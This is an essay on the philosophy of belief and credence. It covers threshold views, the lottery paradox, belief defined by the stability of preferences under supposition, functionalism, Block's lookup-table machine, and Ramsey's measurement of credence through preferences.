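# Belief defined by the stability of answers, and whether AI systems have beliefs on such definitions

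## Belief, confidence and the problem of relating them

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be true. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, and people can hold them without thinking about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples the beliefs that one has a head and that a coffee mug is on the desk. People are also more or less confident of things, and it is hard to say how confidence relates to belief. Suppose Nadia wants bread and is 95% sure that the shop is open. Perhaps that is confident enough to count as believing it is open. Or perhaps her confidence doesn't settle whether she believes it, which depends instead on how she uses the proposition in deciding whether to go.

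Several philosophers have developed the latter thought into a definition. They say Nadia believes that the shop is open if supposing it is open changes nothing in her preferences, her answers to the questions she cares about, or what she is confident of, depending on the definition. These philosophers were dissatisfied with the idea that 95% confidence is enough for belief, but their definitions use its vocabulary, so that vocabulary comes first.

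### Credence, supposition and expected utility

Outright belief is all-or-nothing. Nadia either believes that the shop is open or she doesn't. A credence is a degree of confidence, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and hers is 0.95. Bayesian epistemology studies how credences ought to fit together and change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* starts from a list of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true. The credences in these possibilities may not be negative and must add up to 1. The credence in any proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

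Say that Nadia also has some doubt about whether the shop has bread left. Conditionalising on "the shop is open" then takes her from the middle column to the right-hand one:

| Possibility | Credence | Credence given that the shop is open |
|---|---|---|
| Open, with bread | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Open, no bread | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Closed | 0.05 | 0 |

The probability that the shop is closed drops to zero. The probabilities of the other two possibilities must again sum to 1, so Nadia divides each by 0.95. This keeps bread four times as likely as no bread and raises her credence that she will get bread from 0.76 to 0.80. Bayesians mostly use this procedure as a rule for learning, but it also works for supposition. Nadia is only supposing that the shop is open, since she has not been past it. The 0.80 is her conditional credence, written Pr(bread | open), which is her confidence that she will get bread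 on the supposition that the shop is open.

Decision theory connects credences to choices by adding utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each outcome is for the person choosing. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence in that outcome. If coming home with bread has a utility of 10 for Nadia, a wasted walk −2 and staying in 0, then walking to the shop has an expected utility of 0.76 × 10 + 0.24 × (−2) = 7.12. This is higher than the 0 for staying in, so she should go.

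That calculation did not use what Nadia believes outright, and some philosophers conclude that nobody needs the notion of outright belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* quotes Richard Jeffrey, who suspected that the ordinary idea of belief was a leftover. It also describes what Mark Kaplan called the Bayesian Challenge, which is to show how an account of rationality would be poorer without outright belief. Other philosophers are sceptical of credences instead. Gilbert Harman held that people have very few explicit credences, and Terence Horgan compared Bayesian epistemology to alchemy.

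Most philosophers who write on this keep both notions and look for the link between them. Brian Weatherson (2005), in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, argues that the link must be tight. He sees no evidence that the mind has one system for representing things as probable and another for representing them as true. If there were two systems, they should be able to vary independently, and he finds it hard to imagine what that would look like. On his view, Nadia's credences and her circumstances together determine what she believes. The argument is rather quick, and Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, notes a growing literature in support of dualism, the view that belief and credence are different attitudes with different roles. Anyone who accepts Weatherson's view must also explain how credences help determine beliefs.

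### The threshold view

The simplest account identifies belief with certainty, or credence 1. It is attractive because if two propositions each have probability 1, so do their conjunction and anything that follows from it. But it sets far too high a standard for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example of Roorda's about Millard Fillmore, the thirteenth president of the United States. A person can believe that Fillmore was the thirteenth president while being more confident that he either was or was not a president at all. She can also sensibly refuse a bet that would win her a dollar if he was the thirteenth and lose her a million if he wasn't, although at credence 1 she ought to take it. And because conditionalising never lowers a credence of 1, on this account no evidence to which she had assigned a nonzero probability could change her mind.

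Some philosophers therefore retreat to the threshold view, that believing a proposition is having a credence in it above some number below 1. Richard Foley, whom Silva quotes, says that to believe something is to be "sufficiently confident of its truth". This is a claim about what belief is. Foley's Lockean thesis is the corresponding claim about rationality, that it is rational to believe a proposition exactly when it is rational to be sufficiently confident of it. Defenders of either claim may set one threshold for everybody or let it vary with the context. Nadia believes that the shop is open if the threshold is fixed at 0.9, but not if it is fixed at 0.96.

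But why 0.9, or 0.96? Following Robert Stalnaker, Weatherson objects that any number looks arbitrary. Nothing much seems to separate a person with a credence of 0.9786 from a person with a credence of 0.9875. Put the threshold at 0.98, though, and only the latter is a believer, which is supposed to be an important difference between people. (Avoiding this embarrassment is a large part of the appeal of credence 1, the one high number that is plainly special.)

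The usual defence is that the boundary is vague, like the boundary of "tall". Weatherson doubts that this helps, because most theories of vagueness still imply a cutoff. On some, the cutoff is a sharp number that nobody can know. On others, a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, each with its own sharp number, so "there is a cutoff somewhere" still comes out true. Fuzzy logic, which lets statements be true to a degree, might avoid a cutoff, but Weatherson thinks it has deep problems. *On the Arbitrariness Objection to the Threshold View* (2017) replies directly to him and reformulates the view to allow fuzzy thresholds without taking sides on what vagueness is.

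How serious a problem the arbitrary threshold is depends on what the concept of belief is for. No one minds that "tall" has an arbitrary boundary, because nothing depends on being just over it. If "believes" is also a rough label for the upper end of a scale, the objection is almost harmless. The objection is serious if believing something is supposed to affect how a person reasons, because their reasoning should then change at the threshold, and it doesn't change when their confidence reaches 0.98.

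### Why conjunctions fall below the threshold

The other standard problem is that, on the threshold view, someone can believe two claims without believing that both are true. If the threshold is still 0.9 and Nadia has a credence of 0.92 that the pharmacy is open and 0.92 that the library is open, she believes each claim. If neither claim has any bearing on the other, her credence that both places are open is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.846, so she does not believe that both are open. Stalnaker, whom Weatherson quotes, complains that nobody can intelligibly accept each premise of an argument, grant that the argument is valid, and then object to its conclusion. On the threshold view, Nadia can do this while her credences remain coherent.

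Changing the threshold does not solve this problem. For any threshold r below 1, two independent propositions with credences between r and the square root of r each meet the threshold, but their conjunction does not. If the threshold is 0.99, two such propositions with credences of 0.992 have a conjunction with a probability of about 0.984. The probability falls further as more independent claims are added. Silva gives an example of twelve, each with a probability of 0.9, whose conjunction has a probability of about 0.28.

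Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox shows that defining belief as confidence above a threshold can lead to contradiction. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. With a threshold of 0.99, a person believes of each ticket that it will lose. If she may combine these beliefs, she believes that all the tickets will lose, which contradicts her belief that one will win. The same problem arises for any higher threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough.

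Kyburg himself concluded that rational people need not believe the conjunction of the things they believe. This view has much in its favor. Small risks of error add up, and an author may stand by each sentence of her book while expecting an error somewhere in it, a case known as the preface paradox. Someone who always believes the conjunction of her beliefs will sometimes believe things she considers much more likely false than true.

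When Nadia plans her morning, she reasons, "The pharmacy is open, the library is open, so I can do both errands." This is ordinary reasoning, but if Kyburg is right, she may not combine the two premises until she has checked that their joint probability is still high enough. Her conclusion then rests on the probabilities, and her outright beliefs add nothing, as Jeffrey suspected. Rejecting conjunction therefore saves the threshold view but gives up what made outright belief seem worth having, which is that one can reason from it without keeping track of the risk.

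Another difficulty concerns what a person ought to believe, so it bears on the Lockean thesis more than on the threshold view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Lara Buchak in which a bus hits a parked car during the night. In one version, the blue company runs 90% of the buses in the area. In the other, the blue and red companies run equal numbers, and an eyewitness who is 90% reliable reports that the bus was blue. The credence that a blue bus did it is 0.9 in both versions, yet a company's share of the traffic looks like a poor reason for concluding that it is guilty, and courts do not convict on statistics alone. Buchak concludes that the kind of evidence matters as well as the degree of confidence. This challenges any formula that derives rational belief from credences alone, including a threshold.

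### Strong and weak belief

In everyday English, "belief" may not refer to a state from which people reason, though all of the above assumes that it does. "She thinks it's raining, but she isn't sure" is a natural thing to say. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, argue that the everyday notion of belief is weak, so that a person may be entitled to believe something without having the evidence she would need to assert it. Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, illustrates their position with a television panellist who, when asked who will win football's Champions League, answers "I think Tranmere will win". She may say this merely because she considers Tranmere the most likely winner, and in a field of forty teams her credence could be as low as 3%.

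Whether English works this way is disputed. Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, replies that the linguistic tests behind the argument give different results for other everyday expressions for belief. Weatherson avoids this dispute. He is interested in the psychological side of knowledge, the state a person is in when, as far as she can tell, she knows, and it matters little to him which English word fits that state best. Following Julia Staffel, he says that a person who relies on an outright belief in her reasoning rules out the possibility that it is false, whereas a person who relies on a high credence still weighs that possibility.

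The discussion from here on is about this strong state, and there is a decent argument that philosophers need it whatever "believe" means. Much of the theory of action assumes that someone who intends an end, and believes that a certain step is necessary for it, makes a mistake if she does not intend the step. This principle is false if "believes" is read in the weak sense. If the panellist intends to be at the winners' parade, and her best guess is that this means going to Tranmere, she makes no mistake if she doesn't plan to take the train there.

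The weak notion also makes the conjunction problem much less serious, because no one expects to be able to chain guesses together. Something like a threshold may even be the right account of the weak notion, although the panellist's 3% shows that the threshold could not be a fixed number above a half. The threshold view faces a serious problem as an account of the strong state, since ruling out a possibility differs from giving it a low probability.

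### What supposing adds

The later definitions share the idea that supposing a proposition makes no difference to someone who already believes it. If Nadia has ruled out that the shop is closed, asking her to suppose that it is open gives her nothing new to work with. The definitions differ on where to look for a difference. In 2005 Weatherson looked at preferences, because he held the functionalist view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays in reasoning and action. He proposed that a person believes a proposition if conditionalising on it changes none of her preferences among the options that matter to her. In later work he looks at her answers to questions. Hannes Leitgeb, in his stability theory, looks at whether the proposition's own probability stays high under other suppositions.

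Nadia's case shows how this test differs from a confidence threshold. Supposing that the shop is open, walking there has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6, compared with 7.12 without the supposition. Walking there is better than staying in either way, so by this test she believes that the shop is open.

She could also telephone first to ask whether the shop is open, and skip the walk if it isn't. The call is worth 0.95 × 7.6 = 7.22, minus the trouble of making it. If she has to hunt for the number and the trouble comes to 0.5, the call is worth 6.72 and she prefers just to walk, as she also does on the supposition that the shop is open. If the number is already on her screen and the trouble is only 0.05, the call is worth 7.17 and she prefers to ring. But on the supposition that the shop is open, ringing only wastes 0.05, so she prefers to walk. Supposing that the shop is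 open now changes her preference, so by this test she does not believe that it is open, even though her credence has been 0.95 throughout. It is fair to ask whether a telephone number on a screen can make that much difference to what someone believes, and much of the argument over these definitions is about cases like this.

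## Arguments for defining belief by its role

A telephone number on a screen can change what Nadia believes only if believing is a matter of how she reasons and acts. Functionalists about belief hold that it is. For them, what a belief is made of does not matter, just as a brick and a dictionary are both doorstops if they hold a door open.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes three parts of belief's role. Evidence typically produces beliefs, as when Nadia sees lights in the shop window and comes to believe that the shop is open. Beliefs then serve as fixed points in reasoning, and they lead people to act in ways that would get them what they want if the beliefs were true. Functionalists can disagree about which part matters most. In 2005 Weatherson defined belief by preferences, which come at the end of deliberation. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, calls this a mistake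 and focuses instead on the inputs to deliberation.

### Explaining what people do

One argument for functionalism starts from the reason people have for talking about beliefs at all. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. The desire alone would not explain the walk, and neither would the belief. Frank Ramsey was thinking along these lines in 1926 when he described the degree of a belief as a causal property of it, roughly the extent to which a person is ready to act on it. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker later developed general theories of this kind. The argument goes roughly like this:

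1. People attribute beliefs in order to explain what someone does, together with what she wants.
2. These explanations depend on what causes a belief and what it causes in turn. They do not depend on its physical make-up.
3. If people introduce a kind of state in order to explain something, then any state that does what they took it to do is a state of that kind.

So a state is Sydney's belief that there is beer in the fridge if it combines with her desire for beer to send her to the fridge, and combines with her other desires and beliefs in the corresponding ways.

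The argument does not show that anyone has beliefs. Chemists once introduced phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, but nothing turned out to do what they thought phlogiston did. Some philosophers, known as eliminativists, expect the same to be true of belief. Functionalists can accept this possibility because their claim is about what a state would have to do to be a belief.

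People also don't always talk about beliefs to explain actions. In *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, Westra argues that when people attribute a belief to someone, they are sometimes mostly describing that person's social identity. But he concludes that people have two concepts of belief. The argument still applies to the one they use to keep track of what others take to be true.

A more serious problem is that no particular behaviour goes with a given belief. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, credits this objection to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Sydney's belief about the beer sends her to the fridge only if she wants a beer, doesn't think someone has poisoned it, and isn't avoiding a flatmate in the kitchen. If enough of her other mental states change, she will stop going to the fridge even though she still has the belief. This is a very strong objection to behaviourism,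 which equates each mental state with a disposition to behave in certain ways.

Functionalists reply by defining the mental states together. Lewis collects all the common-sense claims about how perceptions, beliefs, desires and actions affect one another, then replaces the words for mental states with variables. Beliefs and desires are whatever states fit the resulting pattern. This is like solving two equations with two unknowns, where finding x requires both equations.

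This still leaves the question of what counts as behaviour. Speaks (2004), in *Is functionalism compatible with psychologism?*, raises this question for a sample theory built from Stalnaker's book *Inquiry*. On that theory, part of believing something is being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. If "act" means "act intentionally", and acting intentionally means acting because of one's beliefs and desires, the definition is circular. Functionalists could avoid the circle by talking only about bodily movements. But Jennifer Hornsby objects that common sense has no rules linking beliefs about beer to movements described that way. Functionalists who take this route therefore have to leave it to psychologists to discover a belief's role, a position called psychofunctionalism.

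### Reducing belief to other mental states

Weatherson does not have to solve this problem, because he claims less. Lewis and Putnam wanted to use only non-mental facts about inputs, outputs and causes to say what mental states are. Weatherson reduces belief to preference, which is itself a mental state. He adds that his theory is compatible with a thoroughly anti-functionalist account of preference, and that the complications functionalists usually build into their theories of belief will appear in the analysis of preference instead. The threshold view also reduces belief to other mental states, credences, though Weatherson considers this reduction crude.

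Weatherson's position is a version of decision-theoretic functionalism, which defines belief by its role in a system of preferences, utilities and credences. We can use it to work out what Nadia believes once we know what she prefers, but to decide whether an octopus or a machine has beliefs, we would first have to settle whether it has preferences. An account of preference could face all the difficulties that Weatherson has just set aside.

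### The argument from octopuses

Hilary Putnam's argument for functionalism was originally about pain. He opposed the view that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam points out that a defender of that view has to find a state that occurs in every creature that is in pain and could not occur in one that cannot feel pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all feel pain, but their brains are very different. The same state would also have to occur in any extraterrestrials that feel pain. And since the theory is that every mental state is a brain state, it is false if even one mental state, such as hunger, has one physical basis in mammals and another in octopuses.

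Putnam allows that pain might have the same physical basis in every creature that feels it, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved from different kinds of cells into nearly identical structures. But he thinks it far more likely that the physical states differ while the organisation is similar. He models an organism as a machine with a table that gives, for each combination of internal state and sensory input, the probabilities of the next internal state and of each movement. Two creatures with different chemistry can share the relevant parts of such a table, and on Putnam's hypothesis being in pain is having the right kind of organisation and receiving certain inputs.

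The same reasoning applies to belief if creatures with very different brains can believe the same thing, for example that there is food behind a rock. This premise is somewhat less secure than the one about pain, because Donald Davidson and others have held that only creatures with language have beliefs. But the argument also works with a Martian that speaks English and lives and works as people do, and it seems implausible that a difference in chemistry could prevent it from having beliefs.

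A defender of the brain-state view could say that hunger is the state "mammal-hunger-chemistry or octopus-hunger-chemistry". Putnam briefly dismisses this as ad hoc. I think it is ad hoc because nothing about the two chemical states explains why they belong together, except that they do the same job.

A more worrying objection is that functionalism is too generous. Block imagines a body that looks and acts like a person but is run by a crowd of tiny men inside it, whose states mirror the causal roles of a person's mental states. Functionalists seem to have to say that this body has a mind, and many are willing to. William Lycan replies that the example only seems absurd because we are looking too closely. Someone who shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a human brain would also see nothing that looked like a mind. Block answers with a version in which a single little man runs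 the body, so there is no crowd to distract us, but he concedes that intuitions about such cases are too easy to manipulate to stand on their own. The example is arguably weaker against belief than against pain, because it is easier to accept that the body believes the fridge is in the kitchen than that it hurts.

### Block's lookup-table machine

Block uses his best-known example to attack a different idea, that sensible conversation is enough for intelligence. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being clever. The idea comes from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible or prejudiced, so Block improves the proposal before attacking it. On the improved version, a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

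He then describes a machine that has this capacity. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that a person could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine does the same with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth. It never does anything else. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that the cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers.

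The obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block calculates that an hour's conversation might consist of 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is. Daniel Dennett suggested requiring that a system give sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially. But this adds a condition on what happens inside the system, and Block wanted his opponents to concede that such a condition is needed. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, instead attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, and denies that Block has shown its inner processes to be relevant.

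Block objects that the machine's processing is too simple. He does not think that a mind has to work like a human one, and he would count Martians as intelligent even if their psychology differed from ours in many ways.

A functionalist can agree with him about the machine. If Aunt Bertha believes that the shop is open, that belief helps to explain her answers about where to buy bread, whether to take her purse and when to leave. In the machine, no single state helps to explain all of these answers. Each reply comes from an entry for the whole conversation so far, and the entries have no effect on one another. So the example refutes the view that beliefs are patterns in what a system says, but not the view that they are states with a certain role inside it.

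This example also matters for definitions based on supposition. The programmers' list would include conversations in which the judge asks Bertha where she would buy bread, and others in which he first tells her to suppose that the shop is open. If Bertha would give the same answer in both cases, so will the machine. Stable answers are therefore not sufficient for belief, and it also matters how the system produces them. Weatherson's 2005 definition does better because it requires preferences, which the machine presumably lacks. But anyone who attributes preferences on the basis of answers alone must still count the machine as a believer.

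### Dispositions or stored representations

Dispositionalists hold that whether someone believes something depends very little on what is inside them. On their view, to believe there is beer in the fridge is just to be disposed to go there for beer, to feel surprised if there is none, to draw certain conclusions, and so on. Eric Schwitzgebel, the main current defender of the view, calls it superficial and considers that a strength. Representationalists instead hold that believing something means having a certain relation to a mental representation of it, perhaps a sentence in an inner language.

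Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a representationalist version of psychofunctionalism. They argue that beliefs cause actions and other beliefs, and that a disposition cannot do this by itself. A glass breaks because something hits it, not because of its fragility alone. If the dispositionalist replies that some underlying state does the causing, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask what that state is. They see no prospect of matching each belief to a kind of brain state, and if the state is a mental representation, the dispositionalist has accepted their view.

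People who define belief by its role also appeal to experiments. In one from 1956, people sorting cards were much faster and more accurate at making a pile of "spades and clubs" than at making a pile of "non-diamonds and non-hearts". Both descriptions pick out the same cards, but people represent the two tasks differently, and the version with two negations takes longer to apply. A dispositionalist can say that believing the task to be the second one involves a disposition to sort slowly, but this merely restates the result.

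In another, from 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave people a dull job turning knobs and then offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it was fun. Afterwards the people who got $1 said they liked the job more than the people who got $20 did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by saying that $1, unlike $20, seems too little to justify lying. On their account, the people who got $1 believed that they were good people but also that they had lied for no good reason, and they escaped the discomfort of this clash by coming to believe that the job had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that laws of this kind define the role of belief, and that common sense would not have predicted them.

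The results seem to require something inside the person that explains her dispositions, but it is debatable whether that thing is the belief. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel defends his approach partly by arguing that it directs attention to what we ought to care about, which is how people act and react overall. Someone who shares that interest could accept all the experimental results and still use "belief" for the overall pattern of action and reaction.

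The two sides disagree about one of Schwitzgebel's cases. A man reads an email saying that a bridge is closed, drives towards it anyway, and remembers the email only when he gets there. Schwitzgebel says that on the way he partly believes that the bridge is closed and partly doesn't. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that he may have stored the belief and failed to access it, and they think experiments can uncover the answers to such questions. By Weatherson's test, the man does not believe while driving that the bridge is closed, because supposing that it is closed would change which route he prefers. A definition in terms of preferences thus picks out the information that is guiding someone now, so it will miss some beliefs if beliefs are stored representations.

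### One system or two

Functionalism does not settle how outright belief relates to credence, because each could have its own role. Weatherson tries to settle this by arguing that a single system underlies both, citing the lack of evidence for two systems and the difficulty of imagining them varying independently. He allows that the mind probably contains many systems of representation, such as those for sight and hearing, but does not accept that belief and credence belong to separate ones. If he is right, a person who has the credences already has the beliefs, so there is no separate question about which beliefs she ought to have given her credences.

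Weatherson finds it hard to imagine a person's beliefs varying while all her credences stay the same. Buchak's bus case does not refute this claim, because some of the person's credences differ between the two versions of the case. She can be 90% confident in both versions that a blue bus hit the car, and believe it when she has an eyewitness but not when she has only statistics. But other credences differ, such as her credence that somebody saw the accident.

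The most direct challenge to Weatherson's argument disputes his claim about the evidence. Weisberg (2020), in *Belief In Psyontology*, surveys work in cognitive psychology and concludes that there are two kinds of belief, categorical and graded, neither more basic than the other. If Weisberg is right, the first step of Weatherson's argument fails. Weatherson could still say that the two kinds never vary independently, but he would need a new reason.

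Even if there is only one system, it might not be a system of credences. In *The Tale of Bella and Creda*, Sturgeon imagines two creatures. Creda has beliefs by having high credences. Bella has credences by having beliefs about probabilities, so her 0.95 credence that the shop is open consists in believing that the probability that it is open is 0.95. A functionalist might see no real difference between them, since both have beliefs and credences and they differ only in how their minds produce them.

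Sturgeon argues that this is wrong, because Bella and Creda cannot share a normal human set of attitudes. Suppose that they have the same beliefs and credences, and that both believe the shop is open. Creda's belief consists in a high credence, say 0.95. Bella must have that credence too, which for her means believing that the probability is 0.95. Creda must then share this belief about probability, which for her means having a high credence in it, say 0.9. So Bella has to believe that there is a probability of 0.9 that the probability is 0.95, and Creda has to believe this as well. Because this process never ends, both need infinitely many beliefs of growing complexity. Humans don't have infinitely many such beliefs, so at most one of the two can be a model of us.

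One could reply that nobody has any practical use for the more complicated beliefs, so creatures that match us up to some level of complexity are close enough. Sturgeon answers that functionalism covers every difference in how a mind works, including differences that never matter in practice. He also argues that Bella and Creda cannot both be possible. That argument relies on the principle that if one state amounts to another anywhere, it does so everywhere, and some metaphysicians reject this principle. The argument about endless beliefs does not need it and is more convincing.

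Sturgeon restricts that argument to views on which beliefs and credences correspond one to one. Weatherson's view isn't quite like this, since Nadia's credence of 0.95 amounts to a belief when the telephone number is hard to find but not when it is on her screen. But he still treats credence as more basic than belief, and the claim that there is only one system gives him no reason to prefer Creda's kind of mind to Bella's. To justify that preference, he needs an account of credence that doesn't already rely on beliefs about probability. Decision theorists have tried to build one from a person's preferences between gambles.

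## Measuring confidence by preference

The simplest gamble to start with is a bet. Suppose someone offers Nadia a ticket that pays $1 if Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth president and nothing if he wasn't. She would rather have the ticket than nothing, and rather have a dollar than the ticket. On the betting interpretation, which goes back to Bruno de Finetti, her credence depends on how close the ticket comes to the dollar in her preferences. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, writes this as a formula, where U stands for utility:

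Pr(Fillmore) = (U(ticket) − U(nothing)) / (U($1) − U(nothing))

If the ticket's utility for Nadia is two thirds of the way from the utility of nothing to the utility of the dollar, her credence is 2/3. The formula comes from solving the expected utility rule for the credence, and it assumes that her credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1.

Decision-theoretic functionalists about credence think that a state is a credence of a given strength, such as 2/3, because it combines with utilities to produce preferences, at least roughly as this formula describes. Weatherson needs this kind of account because it doesn't mention beliefs about probability. Elliott points out that his confidence that he will never be a karaoke world champion is about his singing, not about probabilities.

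But the formula requires utilities, and dollar prices are a poor substitute for them, because a person's second $50 may matter less to her than her first. Nadia's preferences between gambles depend on both her utilities and her credences, so using them to measure either seems to require already knowing the other. In 1926, Frank Ramsey found a way to avoid this circularity.

### Ramsey's method

Ramsey starts with a proposition that Nadia considers exactly as likely to be true as false, and that is "ethically neutral" for her, meaning that she doesn't care whether it is true, apart from what she might win or lose by it. Suppose the proposition is that a coin hidden under a cup has landed heads. If Nadia thought heads was a good omen, she would value $100 along with heads more than $100 along with tails, and her choices would reflect this as well as her credences.

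To check that she considers heads as likely as tails, Ramsey would offer her a choice between "$100 if heads, nothing if tails" and "nothing if heads, $100 if tails". If she is indifferent, her credence in heads must be 1/2. MacBride, Marion and colleagues (2023), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, give the algebra. Writing b for her credence in heads, her indifference means that

b × U($100) + (1 − b) × U($0) = b × U($0) + (1 − b) × U($100)

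which simplifies to

(2b − 1) × (U($100) − U($0)) = 0.

She prefers $100 to nothing, so the difference in utility is not zero, and b has to be 1/2. We can work this out without knowing her utilities or asking her how probable she thinks heads is.

The coin can now measure utilities. Suppose that Nadia is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", where the letters stand for any outcomes. Because heads and tails have equal weight, U(A) + U(D) = U(B) + U(C). It follows that U(A) − U(B) = U(C) − U(D), so going from B to A is worth exactly as much to her as going from D to C. Being able to compare differences like this is enough to build a scale. As with a thermometer, two points are a free choice, and the comparisons determine the rest. If nothing is 0 and $100 is 100, her preferences might give these results:

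| Sure amount | Gamble she likes equally | Utility of the sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $100 if heads, nothing if tails | (100 + 0) / 2 = 50 |
| $65 | $100 if heads, $40 if tails | (100 + 50) / 2 = 75 |

Finally, Ramsey would use this scale to measure Nadia's other credences. Suppose she is indifferent between $65 for sure and a ticket that pays $100 if Fillmore was the thirteenth president. The ticket then has a utility of 75, and by the formula her credence is (75 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0.75. Someone who relied on dollar prices would have said 0.65, mistaking her caution about money for doubt about Fillmore.

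Philosophers have questioned whether any propositions are ethically neutral. This problem looks fixable, since Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* proves a similar result that does not require them. A more basic limitation is that the calculations assume Nadia maximises expected utility. If she doesn't, the numbers they produce may not be her credences.

### What representation theorems prove

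Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. No utilities fit these preferences, because tea would need a higher utility than itself. A representation theorem lists conditions on preferences, called axioms, that rule out such cases. It typically shows that if a person's preferences obey the axioms, she can be assigned utilities, and credences that obey the laws of probability, so that she prefers one option to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility. Ramsey sketched such a theorem, and Leonard Savage published a famous one in 1954.

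So far this shows only that at least one set of credences and utilities fits Nadia's preferences, and there may be many. Given her utilities for bread and for a wasted walk, she should prefer walking to the shop over staying in if her credence that she will get bread is above 1/6. That preference alone is as consistent with a credence of 0.2 as with her actual credence of 0.76.

Adding more options narrows the range, but theorists can narrow it to a single set of credences only by assuming that people have preferences about an enormous number of options. Savage assumed an option for every way of assigning outcomes to possibilities. Under one such option, Nadia comes home with bread from the shop if the shop is closed and without bread if it is open. It is hard to believe that she has preferences about options like that, or that her having credences depends on it. James Joyce, whom Elliott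 quotes, says the proofs of uniqueness are mostly "smoke and mirrors".

Even these proofs assume that the person maximises expected utility. Suppose a creature's confidence in each proposition is the square of Nadia's credence, so its confidence is 0.25 in heads and 0.25 in tails. If it weights each outcome by the square root of its confidence, it will have the same preferences as Nadia, although its degrees of confidence break the laws of probability. One could reply that the creature has Nadia's credences on a different scale, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius are scales for the same temperatures. That may be right, but then credences obey the laws of probability partly because decision theorists chose a scale on which they do.

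A theorem shows only that Nadia's preferences are just as they would be if she had certain credences and utilities and maximised expected utility. To conclude that she really has them, one also needs a claim about psychology. Ramsey made one, treating credences as causes of what people do. He and Savage both knew that the claim was an idealisation and that real people violate the axioms. Elliott replies that nearly all rival decision theories keep something close to the betting formula and add to it, for example by including a person's attitude to risk. This is a good reason to think credences and preferences are closely connected, but it does not show that credences are nothing more than patterns of preference.

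### The Zen monk

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) tried to refute this approach with an example. They imagine a Zen monk who is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest and not K2, but who has no preferences at all, so there is no point in asking him to bet on it. They argue that if such a monk is even conceivable, the concept of credence can't be tied to preference. The betting formula doesn't work for him, because a dollar and nothing have the same utility to him and the formula then requires dividing zero by zero.

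Elliott thinks it is a waste of time to reply that the monk must have some preferences, such as for an end to suffering over a kick in the shins. Even if a monk with no preferences is impossible, there are likely to be people with plenty of preferences that fit more than one set of credences. These people would also be a problem for the view that credences just are a person's current preferences. Elliott gives up that view, which he doubts many philosophers ever held.

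He instead defends a view that also takes into account the preferences a person would have in other circumstances. It is hard to find circumstances that reveal how confident someone is. Suppose there are two monks, Zee and Zed, and that Zee is 90% confident that the mountain is Everest while Zed is only 60% confident. David Lewis suggested looking at what people would prefer after learning new evidence, but Zee and Zed would stay indifferent whatever they learned. Lewis also favoured attributing the beliefs that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the person's life, but this doesn't distinguish the monks if they have had the same experiences.

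Elliott suggests keeping the monks' credences fixed and changing their desires. If both monks came to value money as Nadia does, they could choose between $65 for sure, with a utility of 75, and $100 if the mountain is Everest. The gamble has an expected utility of 90 for Zee, who would take it, and 60 for Zed, who would take the $65. The same method works for any two people with different credences in some proposition, because there are always possible desires that would lead them to choose differently.

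This could seem circular, since one has to know the monks' credences to keep them fixed. Elliott answers with the example of a robot called Robo, whose beliefs turn out to be in one compartment and its desires in another. An engineer who can't yet interpret the contents of either can leave one compartment alone, put the other into each of its possible states, and record what Robo would prefer each time. She then looks for the credences that would produce all of these preferences.

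This is a good answer to Eriksson and Hájek, because it connects credences to preferences and still allows for the monk. But it makes credences much harder to measure, since they now depend on what would happen if part of a person's mind were changed. It also assumes that beliefs and desires can change separately. Robo was designed so that they can, but in a human being, a new wish to see Everest might also make the person more confident that the mountain is Everest. Elliott deals with such complications by requiring only an approximate fit, and by looking at what a state does in a typical human whose mind is working well.

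### Betting losses as evidence of incoherence

Ramsey and de Finetti also used bets to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. Credences that break these laws are called incoherent. Suppose Omar has a credence of 0.6 that the shop has bread but 0.5 that it has bread or cake. His credences are incoherent because the shop has bread or cake whenever it has bread, so the second credence should be at least as high as the first.

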